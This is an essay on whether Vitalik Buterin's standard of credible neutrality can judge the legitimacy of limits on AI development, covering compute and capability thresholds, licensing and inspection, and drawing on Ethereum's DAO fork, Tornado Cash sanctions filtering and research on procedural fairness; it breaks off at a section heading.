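# Credible Neutrality as a Test of Legitimacy for Limits on AI Development

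## What is credible neutrality, and which AI rules would it judge?

Credible neutrality is a standard for judging rules and institutions. A rule meets it if anyone can see from its design alone that it favours no particular people. The standard comes from the community around Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin (2020), popularised it in the essay *Credible Neutrality as a Guiding Principle*, which appears in his book *Proof of Stake*. The community has since adopted it as one of its values, and *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again* (2023) lists it beside decentralization and censorship resistance.

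Some governments have imposed legal duties on developers of the most powerful AI models, and some politicians want to stop the building of data centres. Any such limit burdens some companies and countries more than others, so they have reason to ask whether the people who set it were favouring themselves. Credible neutrality offers one way to answer that question. It tests only for favouritism, though, and even a perfectly neutral limit can fail to reduce the danger.

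Buterin starts by observing that people who object when a government spends 5% of national income on chosen projects often accept the same government's enforcement of property rights, which moves far more capital. He grants that this is sometimes simply inconsistent, but he also finds in it a sound principle about designing what he calls mechanisms.

Vitalik Buterin defines a mechanism as "an algorithm plus incentives", meaning a procedure that takes inputs from several people and turns them into a decision they care about. An auction uses bids to decide who gets the item and at what price, and an election uses votes to decide who holds each seat. Private property is also a mechanism, whose inputs are sales and gifts and whose output is a record of who may use what. A mechanism works well when it produces the best available decision given what the participants want, and when they have an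 incentive to take part honestly.

A mechanism is credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it "does not discriminate for or against any specific people". In Buterin's examples, a rule passes this test if it pays 2 ETH (Ethereum's currency) to anyone who mines a block (adds a new block of transactions to a ledger). A decision to give Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code fails, even if he has earned them all. A government policy of granting a 20-year monopoly on any invention passes, though Buterin admits that deciding what qualifies is seriously difficult in borderline cases. A government fails the test if it declares a cure for cancer important and appoints a committee to distribute $1 billion among researchers. Even if the committee is honest, an outsider who sees it fund one laboratory and not another can't tell whether it used good judgement or did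 a favour.

For neutrality to be "credible", each participant must be able to see that the mechanism is fair and that everyone else can see it too. Buterin's reason is that people join a common system only if they expect the others to still be there the next day. Game theorists call the full version of this condition common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Buterin spells out two levels and treats the result as a widely shared notion of legitimacy. He adds that even a relatively uneducated observer should be able to see the fairness, including in the face of hostile propaganda. A fair rule does not meet this standard if only specialists can confirm its fairness.

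### The four rules

Buterin gives four rules for building a credibly neutral mechanism: write no specific people or outcomes into it, make the rules and their execution publicly verifiable, keep it simple, and change it rarely.

A rule that names Bob breaks the ban on naming people. Under the ban on naming outcomes, Buterin holds, a social media platform may show a post less when users downvote it, but a rule that shows posts less if they are prejudiced against blue-eyed people is not neutral. He objects to that rule because the designers, rather than the users, have judged the post. In a free market, Charlie goes bankrupt because buyers stop buying his widgets, not because anyone decreed that David's are better. Most of the information in the result should come from what participants do, and little of it from instructions that the designers fixed beforehand.

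Public verifiability requires operators to publish their rules and let outsiders check that they follow them. The inputs may stay secret, as ballots do. Buterin expects cryptography to allow both secrecy and checking, chiefly through zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. He has also applied the standard outside finance, to Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write and vote on notes that add context to posts, and an open-source algorithm decides which notes appear. In a passage quoted in Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter’s Community Notes*, he called the system "surprisingly close to satisfying the ideal of credible neutrality".

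Simplicity matters because a designer can use any adjustable number in a rule to hide a privilege. If a rule has fifty parameters that interact in complicated ways, some setting of them will probably produce whatever result the designer wants. With one or two parameters, that is much harder. Suppose a law puts a duty on every firm with more than N employees, and there are ten firms of different sizes. There are 1,024 ways to divide them into burdened and spared, but the lawmaker can produce only 11 of these by choosing N, because a cut-off that covers one firm also covers every larger one. A second number, an upper size above which the duty lapses, raises the count to 56, which is enough to burden any single firm and spare the other nine. With a few more conditions, such as region, founding date and line of business, the lawmaker can match almost any list of friends and enemies. Even a single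 cut-off lets the lawmaker single out the largest firm.

Buterin and the economist Glen Weyl make the argument more fully in *Central Planning As Overfitting* (2018). They propose judging how far a scheme amounts to central planning by counting its "knobs", not by how much it changes people's lives. By this count, a carbon tax and a cap on emissions with tradable permits are equally simple because each has one knob: the lawmaker sets either the price or the quantity, and the market determines the other. They argue that a rule with few knobs resists corruption and is also less likely to overfit, which in statistics means fitting past cases so closely that a model fails on new ones.

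Buterin and Weyl's account of simplicity has several complications. A rule with one knob can still favour the wealthy and well connected as a class. A single number can conceal a great deal if important consequences depend on its thousandth decimal place. People also mistake familiarity for simplicity. Americans, for example, find their electoral system simple until they try to explain it to a foreigner. Length alone does little harm when the many parts serve the same few purposes, as the checks and balances of the United States Constitution do. Flexibility does cause harm, and Buterin and Weyl measure it with the VC dimension, a concept from machine learning. This is roughly the largest number of cases for which the knobs can produce every possible pattern of outcomes. It is 1 for the single cut-off on firm size and 2 for the pair of cut-offs.

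The rule against frequent change follows from the same worry. Someone who writes a rule today cannot know who will be best placed to profit from it years later. Buterin borrows the philosophers' phrase "veil of ignorance" for this. People who amend the rule later know where their friends and enemies stand and how each possible change would affect them, so revising it every year gives them a yearly chance to reward their friends.

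### Partial neutrality, and rules that have to work

Buterin does not claim that any mechanism is wholly neutral. He notes that mining rewards favour people with cheap electricity and good access to hardware, and that markets favour the rich. Another of his examples applies directly to regulation. A mechanism that corrects coordination failures has to assume what those failures are, so it disadvantages people whose problems its designers underestimated. The standard therefore works best for comparing rules, since some are much more neutral than others.

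He is harder on "neutrality maximalism", the belief that whatever cannot be done with complete neutrality should not be done at all. When he wrote, the Bitcoin blockchain paid every miner the same 12.5 bitcoin per block and paid developers nothing. It treated the members of each group equally, but software development was underfunded. He therefore adds a second principle, efficacy, which says that a good mechanism also solves the problem people built it for. He writes that a mechanism can be credibly neutral and still be terrible, as critics often say of patents.

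Efficacy is harder to show for some rules than for others. Buterin and Weyl observe that the public trusts aircraft it does not understand because they repeatedly land safely. Most social rules cannot be tested repeatedly in this way. A limit meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never occurred has no such track record, so its usefulness is harder to prove and its visible fairness matters more.

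Buterin accepts an imperfectly neutral mechanism in the short term when a problem is urgent and nobody has yet found a neutral one. To guard against capture, he suggests that designers set an expiry date, or let the rewards fade unless the community explicitly renews them. They can also cap the sum at stake by paying developers from transaction fees rather than newly issued coins, or put the mechanism in a separate layer that its users can abandon together if it goes wrong. An expiry date would transfer easily to a limit on AI, but easy exit would not, because a limit that any developer may leave at will restrains only those who would have held back anyway.

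### Four kinds of limit on AI

The 2020 essay does not mention limits on AI, so any verdict on them must be inferred from its standard, and Buterin has not made that inference himself. His essay *d/acc* (2025), on speeding up defensive technologies, comes close. It applies the phrase "credible neutrality" to funding public goods, projects that benefit very large groups and have no natural business model, but does not use the phrase in the part on AI. There, while proposing a way to pause AI hardware worldwide, he argues against export controls on chips, which he thinks rest on trust in one's own side and distrust of the other. If people must be limited, he writes, it seems better to limit everyone "on an equal footing". He also criticizes SB-1047, a vetoed California bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train, as "overfitted to the present-day situation", a criticism that uses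 the vocabulary of his work with Weyl. Equal footing is a weaker demand than credible neutrality, because a limit could bind everyone equally and still be impossible for outsiders to check.

His latest statement on slowing AI rests on yet another ground, efficacy. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he called a slowdown in the growth of computing power for AI "quite net good". He argued that better algorithms would keep the delay short and that the world would gain time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological risks.

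The limits come in four kinds. One is a compute threshold, an amount of computing power, or compute, above which legal duties or limits apply. Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total compute of a training run to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days. The article recommends using the threshold as a filter, so that models that cross it face tests and reporting duties. A stricter law could ban training runs above the threshold.

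A capability threshold is a level of tested ability, such as help with cyberattacks, above which duties or limits apply. The argument for using one is that compute only loosely predicts ability. More compute lowers a model's prediction error fairly smoothly, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, but skill at real tasks can jump suddenly. Early models in the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then rose well above chance at 2·10²² FLOP. Tested ability is a more direct measure of danger than a count of operations, but somebody has to choose the tests, run them and decide what score is too high.

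Under a licensing regime, nobody may carry out an activity, such as training a very large model, until an authority permits it. A threshold can determine who must apply, but the authority then makes a decision about each applicant. If published conditions settle that decision, the licence resembles Buterin's patent rule, including its disputes over borderline cases. If officials have discretion, meaning they use their own judgement where no published rule settles the case, the licence resembles his cancer committee.

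An inspection regime lets outsiders check whether a developer or a state follows a rule, but it sets no limit itself. It provides the verification that Buterin asks of every mechanism. It also creates a new source of suspicion, because inspectors choose where to look and may see trade or military secrets.

None of these rules is as tidy a mechanism as an auction, but neither are Buterin's own examples of patents and content moderation. Each rule takes something from many parties (a FLOP count, a test score, an application, a set of records) and returns a decision that matters to them. His ban on specific outcomes is harder to apply, because every safety limit aims to prevent a particular disaster. Read strictly, the ban would condemn all such limits whatever their design, along with patents, which exist to bring about more inventions. His examples support a narrower reading, in which a rule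 may have a purpose as long as the people who write it do not decide in advance whose conduct breaks it. A duty on every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP appears to meet this condition, although lawmakers can pick the number with one company in mind. A ban on models that officials consider dangerous does worse, because it has the same form as Buterin's example of a ban on posts that moderators consider prejudiced. A published test with a fixed pass mark would shift some of that judgement from officials to whoever writes the test.

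## Why should neutrality make a rule legitimate, and does it?

The case for credible neutrality rests on the prediction that people will follow a rule more willingly if they can see that it favours nobody. The argument is that people who disagree about outcomes can still agree that a procedure is fair. When they can see that it is fair, each can expect the others to accept the result, which gives each a reason to comply.

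The first step is easiest in a case like the coin toss before a football match, where both captains want the same end of the pitch and both accept the toss. It is harder with limits on AI, because the parties also disagree about whether to use any such procedure. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated loses from any procedure that might impose a limit, however fair. It may still prefer a limit that also binds its rivals to one that binds it alone, and the argument depends on at least that much agreement.

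*The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy* (Buterin, 2021) supplies the other two steps. Buterin calls an outcome legitimate if the people in a social setting broadly accept it and help bring it about, each because they expect everyone else to do the same. His simplest example is which side of the road to drive on. If everyone else drives on the right, a driver who prefers the left gains nothing by switching alone. The concept is descriptive, and Buterin notes that an outcome can be legitimate even if you find it horrible.

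He also says that legitimacy matters only in coordination games, where people do best by acting as others act. Whether a limit on AI creates such a game depends on what a developer gains by cheating. Suppose two developers each decide whether to comply with a limit. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 4, and if both break it, each gets 2. A developer that complies alone gets 0, and one that breaks the limit alone gets 3. A developer that thinks the other will comply with probability p expects 4p from complying and 3p + 2(1 − p) from breaking the limit. Complying is better when p is above two-thirds, so visible fairness that raised p from one-half to three-quarters would lead the developer to comply.

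If the payoff for breaking the limit alone rises to 5, because the cheat wins the whole market, then breaking it yields 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from complying for every possible p. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer does better by breaking the limit even if it trusts the other to comply. An expected penalty of 1.5 for each breach restores the coordination game, and complying is again the better choice whenever p is above one-half. So the third step of the argument holds if developers would rather all hold back than race, or if penalties make cheating unattractive. Neutrality can't replace the penalties, but it may help win the agreement of the legislators and foreign governments who would have to impose them.

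Buterin lists six sources of legitimacy and says the list is incomplete. People may accept a rule because of brute force (everyone expects everyone else to be too scared to resist), continuity (they accepted it yesterday), fairness, process (a recognized procedure produced it), performance (its results satisfy them) or participation (they helped to choose it). He cites credible neutrality under fairness and adds that it is not the only kind of fairness. An AI limit that fails the neutrality test could therefore still win acceptance because an elected parliament passed it or because it visibly prevented accidents.

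One of Buterin's own examples of legitimacy is hard to read as an example of credible neutrality. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a blockchain, along with about 20% of its tokens. When he used votes from coins held by exchanges to take control of the chain, the community copied it under a new name, Hive, leaving out the balances of accounts that had taken part in the takeover, including Sun's. Many applications moved to Hive. A general rule could have excluded accounts for this conduct in advance, but the community decided on the exclusion afterwards, knowing exactly whose coins would disappear.

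### Older versions of the same demand

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight requirements that a system of rules must meet to count as law at all. He drew them from the story of an invented king, Rex, who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Five of the requirements overlap with Buterin's four rules.

| Fuller's requirement | Nearest of Buterin's rules |
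|---|---|
| Rules are general | Name no specific people or outcomes |
| Rules are public | Make the rules publicly verifiable |
| Rules do not apply retroactively | None |
| Rules are clear | Keep it simple |
| Rules do not contradict each other | None |
| People are able to comply | None |
| Rules stay fairly constant | Change it rarely |
| Officials follow the declared rules | Make execution publicly verifiable |

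The gaps matter for AI because a duty to prove that a model can never cause harm would be short, public and identical for everyone, yet no developer could meet it. It would amount to a ban that nobody had openly proposed. A penalty for training a large model before the law existed could also be worded generally even if lawmakers knew every company it would hit. On one point Buterin asks for more than Fuller, who wants officials to follow the declared rules. Buterin also wants outsiders to be able to check that they did.

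H. L. A. Hart objected that Fuller's eight requirements make law effective for any purpose, including a wicked one. He remarked that poisoning also has its principles of good practice. His objection applies to Buterin's four rules too, since a cruel law can be general, public, simple and permanent. Buterin's requirement of efficacy doesn't answer it, because someone still has to defend the choice of which problem the law should solve.

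The economists James Buchanan and Roger Congleton gave a political reason for general rules in *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998). Under their generality principle, a government should treat everyone alike so that majorities can't exploit minorities. Suppose a legislature regulates two groups of firms, and the larger group controls it. If a safety limit binds both groups, each gets a payoff of 3. If it binds neither, each gets 2. If it binds only the smaller group, the larger group gets 4 and the smaller gets 1. A larger group that is free to choose will therefore bind only the smaller one. If a constitution forbids unequal treatment, the larger group is just as selfish but has to choose between 3 and 2, so it chooses the limit that benefits both groups.

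The principle leaves open what counts as equal treatment. A fee of $1 million per developer and a fee of 1% of revenue are both general rules, but the first makes every developer pay the same amount, while the second makes them pay the same share of revenue. A lawmaker who knows the firms' accounts can choose whichever rule benefits a favored firm.

Buterin took the phrase "veil of ignorance" from John Rawls. In a thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life, so that none of them could tailor the principles to their own advantage. Buterin relies instead on ignorance that people actually have, which is less complete. Anyone who drafts an AI limit today knows which companies lead the field and which countries they are based in, and is ignorant only of the more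 distant future.

Rawls also distinguished kinds of procedural justice, and the distinction shows what a fair procedure can and can't do for a safety rule. Any result of a fair bet is just, because there is no other standard for judging it. A criminal trial does have another standard, whether the defendant committed the crime, and even a perfectly conducted trial can convict an innocent person. A limit on AI is like the trial, because its procedure can be faultless while the limit stops harmless models and lets dangerous ones through.

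The word "credible" has a different meaning in *Credible Auctions* (2020), by the economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't profit by breaking the rules in ways that no single bidder could detect. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If Ann bids 100 and the next bid is 60, the auctioneer can tell Ann that somebody bid 99 and collect 39 more than the rules allow. Ann sees only her own bid, so she can't detect the lie. In a first-price auction she pays her own bid, so the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing another. Akbarpour and Li prove that, under standard assumptions, an auction that maximizes the seller's expected revenue can have at most two of three properties: being credible, taking place in a single round, and making honest bidding the best strategy.

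This property is separate from neutrality. A first-price auction that gave Bob a published 10% discount would favour him, even though the auctioneer might have no reason to cheat. The second-price auction favours nobody by design, but its operator has a motive to lie. Similarly, an AI regulator's rules might openly favour particular firms, or they might be even-handed on paper while the regulator gains by bending them in private, for example because its staff hope for jobs at the companies they supervise. Buterin's demand for verifiable execution addresses the second problem by exposing the cheating. Akbarpour and Li address it by removing the profit from cheating, which also works where secrecy rules out full disclosure.

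### Neutral in aim, neutral in effect

A rule is neutral in aim if its justification favours nobody, and neutral in effect if its results favour nobody. Political philosophers developed the distinction in arguments about religion and ways of life. If a state funds no church, for reasons that favour no church, some churches will still shrink while others grow. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impracticable for this reason, and he did not require it.

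Credible neutrality falls between neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect. Observers can't confirm neutrality of aim directly because they can't see motives, so Buterin asks them to judge the design instead. He doesn't require neutrality of effect either, since he accepts markets and mining rewards despite their unequal results. Equal effects would be an odd goal for AI limits, because a rule against dangerous models has to burden the developers of those models most.

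Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, raised a deeper doubt in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He worked from Alan Montefiore's definition of neutrality as helping or hindering the parties to a conflict to an equal degree. Whether someone does so depends on the baseline. If a country has always sold grain to one side in a war, continuing helps that side, and stopping harms it compared with last year. AI limits have the same difficulty. Compared with no regulation, a limit takes something away from the leading developers. Compared with a world in which developers pay for the risks they impose on others, it only ends a subsidy. The two baselines give opposite answers about who is being favoured, and the wording of the rule doesn't settle which baseline is right.

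Buterin's partial answer is that neutrality comes in degrees. Even if every baseline is open to dispute, a published limit that applies to every developer is more neutral than one that exempts a minister's relative, on any baseline anyone would publicly defend. This allows designs to be compared, but not for any single design to be certified as neutral. Raz also doubted that neutrality was a good ideal, because he thought governments may promote valuable ways of life over worthless ones. That part of his argument has less force here, because credible neutrality means that a rule doesn't favour particular people, which is compatible with a government valuing safety over speed.

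Critics on the left object instead that equal rules preserve unequal positions. The most famous version is Anatole France's 1894 joke about a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. In AI, the inequality is often in the size of the developers. A safety report that costs $2 million takes 20% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 million a year, but 0.02% of the budget of one that spends $10 billion. A large company might welcome a duty to produce such reports because it keeps small rivals out.

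American employment law offers one way to handle this. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma and passes in two general tests for its better jobs. The requirements were the same for everyone but excluded Black applicants far more often than white ones. The US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could keep a requirement with such an effect only if it was related to job performance. Regulators could similarly accept an unequal burden that depends on danger and reject one that depends only on wealth. They could also scale the duty to the size of the developer. Both remedies have drawbacks by Buterin's standard, because scaling adds another adjustable number and a test of relevance requires someone to judge what is relevant.

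Emergencies challenge the idea of deciding by fixed rules. John Locke argued in 1689 that rulers need a power to act for the public good without the law's direction, and sometimes against it, because legislators can't foresee everything. An official who learns that people are using an AI model to attack hospitals, for example, can't wait for a new rule. Credible neutrality is meant to eliminate officials' discretion, but in such a case that discretion may save lives.

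Constitutions usually limit such discretion with neutral rules. South Africa's constitution limits a declared state of emergency to 21 days. Parliament's lower house can then extend it by up to three months at a time, with a simple majority the first time and 60% of its members after that. Such a clause names nobody, is easy to check, and makes a long emergency harder to maintain than a short one. It resembles the expiry dates that Buterin recommends for imperfectly neutral mechanisms. But it does little to control whom officials use the power against while they hold it. Three weeks is also a long time in a race between AI developers, so an emergency order against one company could change the outcome before any vote took place. I expect people would notice if a rival gained from such an order, and a duty to publish the reasons afterwards would at least let others judge them.

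### Two tests on a blockchain

Ethereum has faced the question of neutrality more than once. In 2016 investors put about 12 million ETH, then worth around $150 million, into The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the blockchain. In June an attacker exploited a flaw in the program and diverted about 3.6 million ETH. Some users argued that the community should respect the withdrawals because the program had allowed them. Developers proposed a hard fork, a change to the protocol that creates a new version of the ledger, to move the money into a contract from which the investors could reclaim it. In an informal vote weighted by coins, about 87% of the vote supported the change, but the voters held only about 5% of all ETH. The fork went ahead on 20 July.

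The fork did badly by Buterin's four rules. It named a specific program, chose the outcome and altered the ledger after the fact. Most users and developers still followed it, and those who refused kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic. In his essay on legitimacy, Buterin observes that the two chains use nearly identical technology but only Ethereum can raise billions of dollars of capital. Departing from neutrality did not destroy the system's legitimacy, and the fork may even have gained some legitimacy from participation and from a result that many people liked. The case also shows why people worry about precedent. In 2017 an accident froze about 514,000 ETH in wallets made by the company Parity, and its developers proposed another change to release the money. This time more coins were voted against the change than for it, so the money stayed frozen and the earlier exception did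 not become a practice.

The filtering of Tornado Cash transactions is a better-measured case. Tornado Cash is a program that pools cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't connect them to later withdrawals. In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted it. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, report that the Treasury accused it of helping to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. A sanctions list is almost the opposite of a credibly neutral rule, because it singles out its targets by name. The Ethereum protocol itself doesn't require anyone to filter transactions.

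Filtering was possible because several parties handle each block before it joins the chain. A builder assembles the transactions, a relay passes the block on, and a proposer, whom the protocol picks at random for each 12-second slot, chooses among the blocks offered without seeing their contents. Early on, relays that promised to obey the sanctions handled more than 80% of the blocks made this way, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023). The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (2023) reports that the share of blocks complying with the sanctions fell from 80% in November 2022 to 27% in May 2023. By then, more than 60% of validators, the participants who propose and approve blocks, used relays that did not filter. Builders then took over the filtering. In December 2023, CoinDesk's *Ethereum's 'Censorship' Problem Is Getting Worse* (2023) reported that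 four of the five biggest builders were leaving out sanctioned transactions.

The shares for relays are based on the relays' own claims to comply, but *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* found that every relay that claimed to comply let some sanctioned transactions through. *SoK* (2022), a survey of defences against abuses in block building, found that when OFAC updated its list on 8 November 2022, none of these relays applied the new entries promptly. It concluded that the sanctions delayed transactions without excluding them. By a simple calculation, if a share f of blocks filters, independently of one another, a sanctioned transaction that pays enough waits on average for 1/(1 − f) blocks. At 80% that is five blocks, or a minute. At 27% it is about 16 seconds, against 12 with no filtering. With 80% filtering, roughly one such transaction in nine would still be waiting after two minutes,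 which could matter in an auction.

Boss and Bodó (2025), in *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism*, judged the result by the standard of credible neutrality. Using data on blocks from September 2022 to October 2023, they found sanctioned transactions in 2.95% of the average relay's blocks, 1.08% of the average builder's and 1.58% of the average validator's. These figures do not measure how much anyone filtered, because they leave out sanctioned transactions that users submitted but nobody included. The variation between actors is more informative, because it meant that a transaction's inclusion depended on timing and on luck in reaching the right builder, relay or validator. Partial enforcement had made the system unfair without keeping the sanctioned transactions out, and Boss and Bodó conclude that both neutrality and compliance "seem compromised".

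In Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), Jon Durfee and Michael Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied Ethereum's ten largest proposers up to December 2023. The top two, which together proposed about 40% of all blocks, kept accepting blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions, even though those blocks paid fees 15% to 23% lower. From August 2023, nearly all such blocks that the two accepted came from a single builder, so they could tell from the builder's name what the blocks contained. Durfee and Lee infer that large participants who valued openness were keeping the system open, and they doubt that its financial incentives helped. If they are right, Ethereum's neutrality depended less on its rules than on the convictions of a few powerful participants, which the rules did not require.

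The sanctions changed users' behaviour far more than the blockchain's. Cristodaro and colleagues found that within a month, Tornado Cash transactions had fallen by more than 90% on each of three blockchains. On Ethereum, weekly deposits fell from an average of more than 3,800, and withdrawals from more than 2,200, to the low hundreds. So a rule that names its targets, and therefore fails Buterin's first condition outright, won widespread compliance through fear of the law, the source of legitimacy he calls brute force.

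The sanctions on Tornado Cash did less well on efficacy. Wu and Bear (2026), in *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, estimate that daily transactions on the service's main version fell by 97%, and cite research suggesting that about 70% of its earlier volume had been lawful. Before the sanctions, about 14% of depositors got their money from centralized exchanges, which run identity checks. Afterwards, fewer than 3% did. Another study they cite found that attackers still used the service in 78% of security incidents on Ethereum up to mid-2025. Wu and Bear conclude that lawful users fled and criminals adapted. A limit on AI could go wrong in the same way if cautious developers obeyed it and reckless ones did not.

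The Block's *Treasury Department lifts sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025) reports that an appeals court ruled in November 2024 that OFAC had exceeded its authority, and that a district court in Texas ordered the sanctions reversed the following January. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list on 21 March 2025. Users did not return in large numbers. The abstract of the study by Cristodaro and colleagues reports a partial and limited recovery, but their weekly counts up to June 2025 show no visible rebound. Many users had moved elsewhere. Wu and Bear report that Railgun, a rival that screens deposits against blacklists, grew from 13% of transactions among such services in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. The two studies conflict on how much money stayed in Tornado Cash. Cristodaro and colleagues find that its Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their holdings within 18 months, while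 Wu and Bear describe continuing net deposits. Neither study measures how many blocks still filtered Tornado Cash transactions after the delisting.

Builders continued to exclude transactions from blocks after the sanctions ended. In *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists*, Spiesberger and Hartenstein (2026) counted an average of 8.3 transactions per block in September 2025 that builders left out even though their fees should have been high enough for inclusion. This count is not comparable with the earlier percentages because it covers much more than sanctions filtering, including transactions that builders displaced for profit. Two builders assembled more than 80% of blocks in 2024 and 2025. Spiesberger and Hartenstein also estimated that a bribe of about €0.10 per slot would have been enough to get a builder to omit the median transaction.

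Ethereum's developers have responded with a plan, called FOCIL, to make neutrality compulsory. A group of validators would list transactions that the next block has to contain. The *Hegotá Headliner Proposal* defends this as a way to preserve fair and equal access. Ameen Soleimani, who founded the privacy service Privacy Pools, objects that it could force American validators to process transactions that their government forbids, DL News reports. A rule that is neutral between users would then put some validators in a worse legal position than others. Spiesberger and Hartenstein object on more practical grounds that an attacker could bribe the whole group for less than €2 per block, because no member is held responsible for an omission. In their alternative, each builder publishes what it left out, a committee checks the list, and the next builder has to include those transactions or lose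 its entire reward. They estimate that this would make sustained exclusion about ten times as expensive. The estimate assumes that everyone involved acts rationally for profit, which the two big proposers who accepted lower fees for the sake of openness did not do.

### What people accept

Psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades whether fair procedures make people accept decisions. For the classic study, *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Those who regarded the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, and their views of legitimacy depended heavily on whether the police and courts had treated them fairly. Tyler relied on people's own reports and did not assign anyone to fair or unfair treatment, so some other trait could explain both their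 belief that the authorities were legitimate and their obedience.

Later researchers ran randomized trials, with mixed results. At some roadside breath tests in Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) had police follow a script that explained the purpose of the stop, invited the driver's views and showed respect. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, although only about 13% of the roughly 21,000 drivers given a questionnaire returned it. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford (2015) tried a similar approach in Scotland, with about 800 replies, trust did not improve and satisfaction fell. David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) trained officers intensively in fair treatment and assigned 120 high-crime places in three American cities to trained or ordinary patrols. Where the trained officers patrolled, recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the comparison places,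 and residents were less likely to say that the police harassed people. Yet residents' ratings of police legitimacy did not differ significantly between the two groups, even though the theory holds that behaviour improves because people come to see the police as more legitimate.

Fairness in these trials mostly meant respect and a chance to speak. Neither depends on the rule being neutral, since police can be rude when they stop drivers under a credibly neutral rule and polite when they enforce one written to help a friend. People can also mistake the appearance of a fair hearing for a real one. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) let some students comment on a task only after the experimenter had announced the decision, when their comments could not change it. Those students still thought the procedure was fairer than students who had no say did. This is a reason to prefer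 Buterin's standard, which requires a design that outsiders can check, over a consultation that only makes participants feel better.

It is less certain that a checkable design would persuade the losers. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) ran many experiments on political decisions, both hypothetical and real. Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the decision mattered far more. A company that loses billions to an AI limit has more at stake than most people in those experiments did, and it can pay lawyers to fight the limit. The case for neutrality may therefore depend less on persuading the companies a limit hurts than on persuading the judges, voters and foreign governments who have to decide whether those companies have a grievance.

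In survey experiments, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019) found that people judged international organizations by both how they took decisions and what they achieved. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and found that 50% said they had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest. The figure for the US military was 49%, and no other group listed scored higher. The survey is old for this field, and it asked about trust in named organizations, whereas credible neutrality is meant for people who lack that trust. None of the experiments above tested credible neutrality, which would require holding the organization and the outcome fixed and varying only how easily an outsider could see that the rule favoured nobody.

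## Can a compute threshold treat every developer alike?

A compute threshold is the closest of the four kinds of limit to Buterin's mining reward, because whether a developer falls under it depends on a single number. The European Union and several American states now use such thresholds in law. These laws impose duties on developers who train large models but don't forbid the training.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many different tasks. Under the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, officials must presume that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more compute than this. The model then counts as one with systemic risk, and its developer has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since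 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and has some duties. Most duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. These are developers whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, and Illinois' SB 315 also combines a compute test with a revenue test.

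### Which side of the line?

The Commission's guidelines give the usual estimate for a large language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that developers train it on. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

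Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Training it on 17 trillion tokens uses 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, although nothing special happens to it at that point.

A developer close to the threshold can stay under it with little loss in performance. The guidelines cite the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, in which prediction error falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.05, so cutting a training run by 10% raises the error by only about half a percent. This matters little to the largest developers, whose runs are far above 10²⁵, but it gives a developer near the threshold a reason to stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴.

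### A line that names nobody

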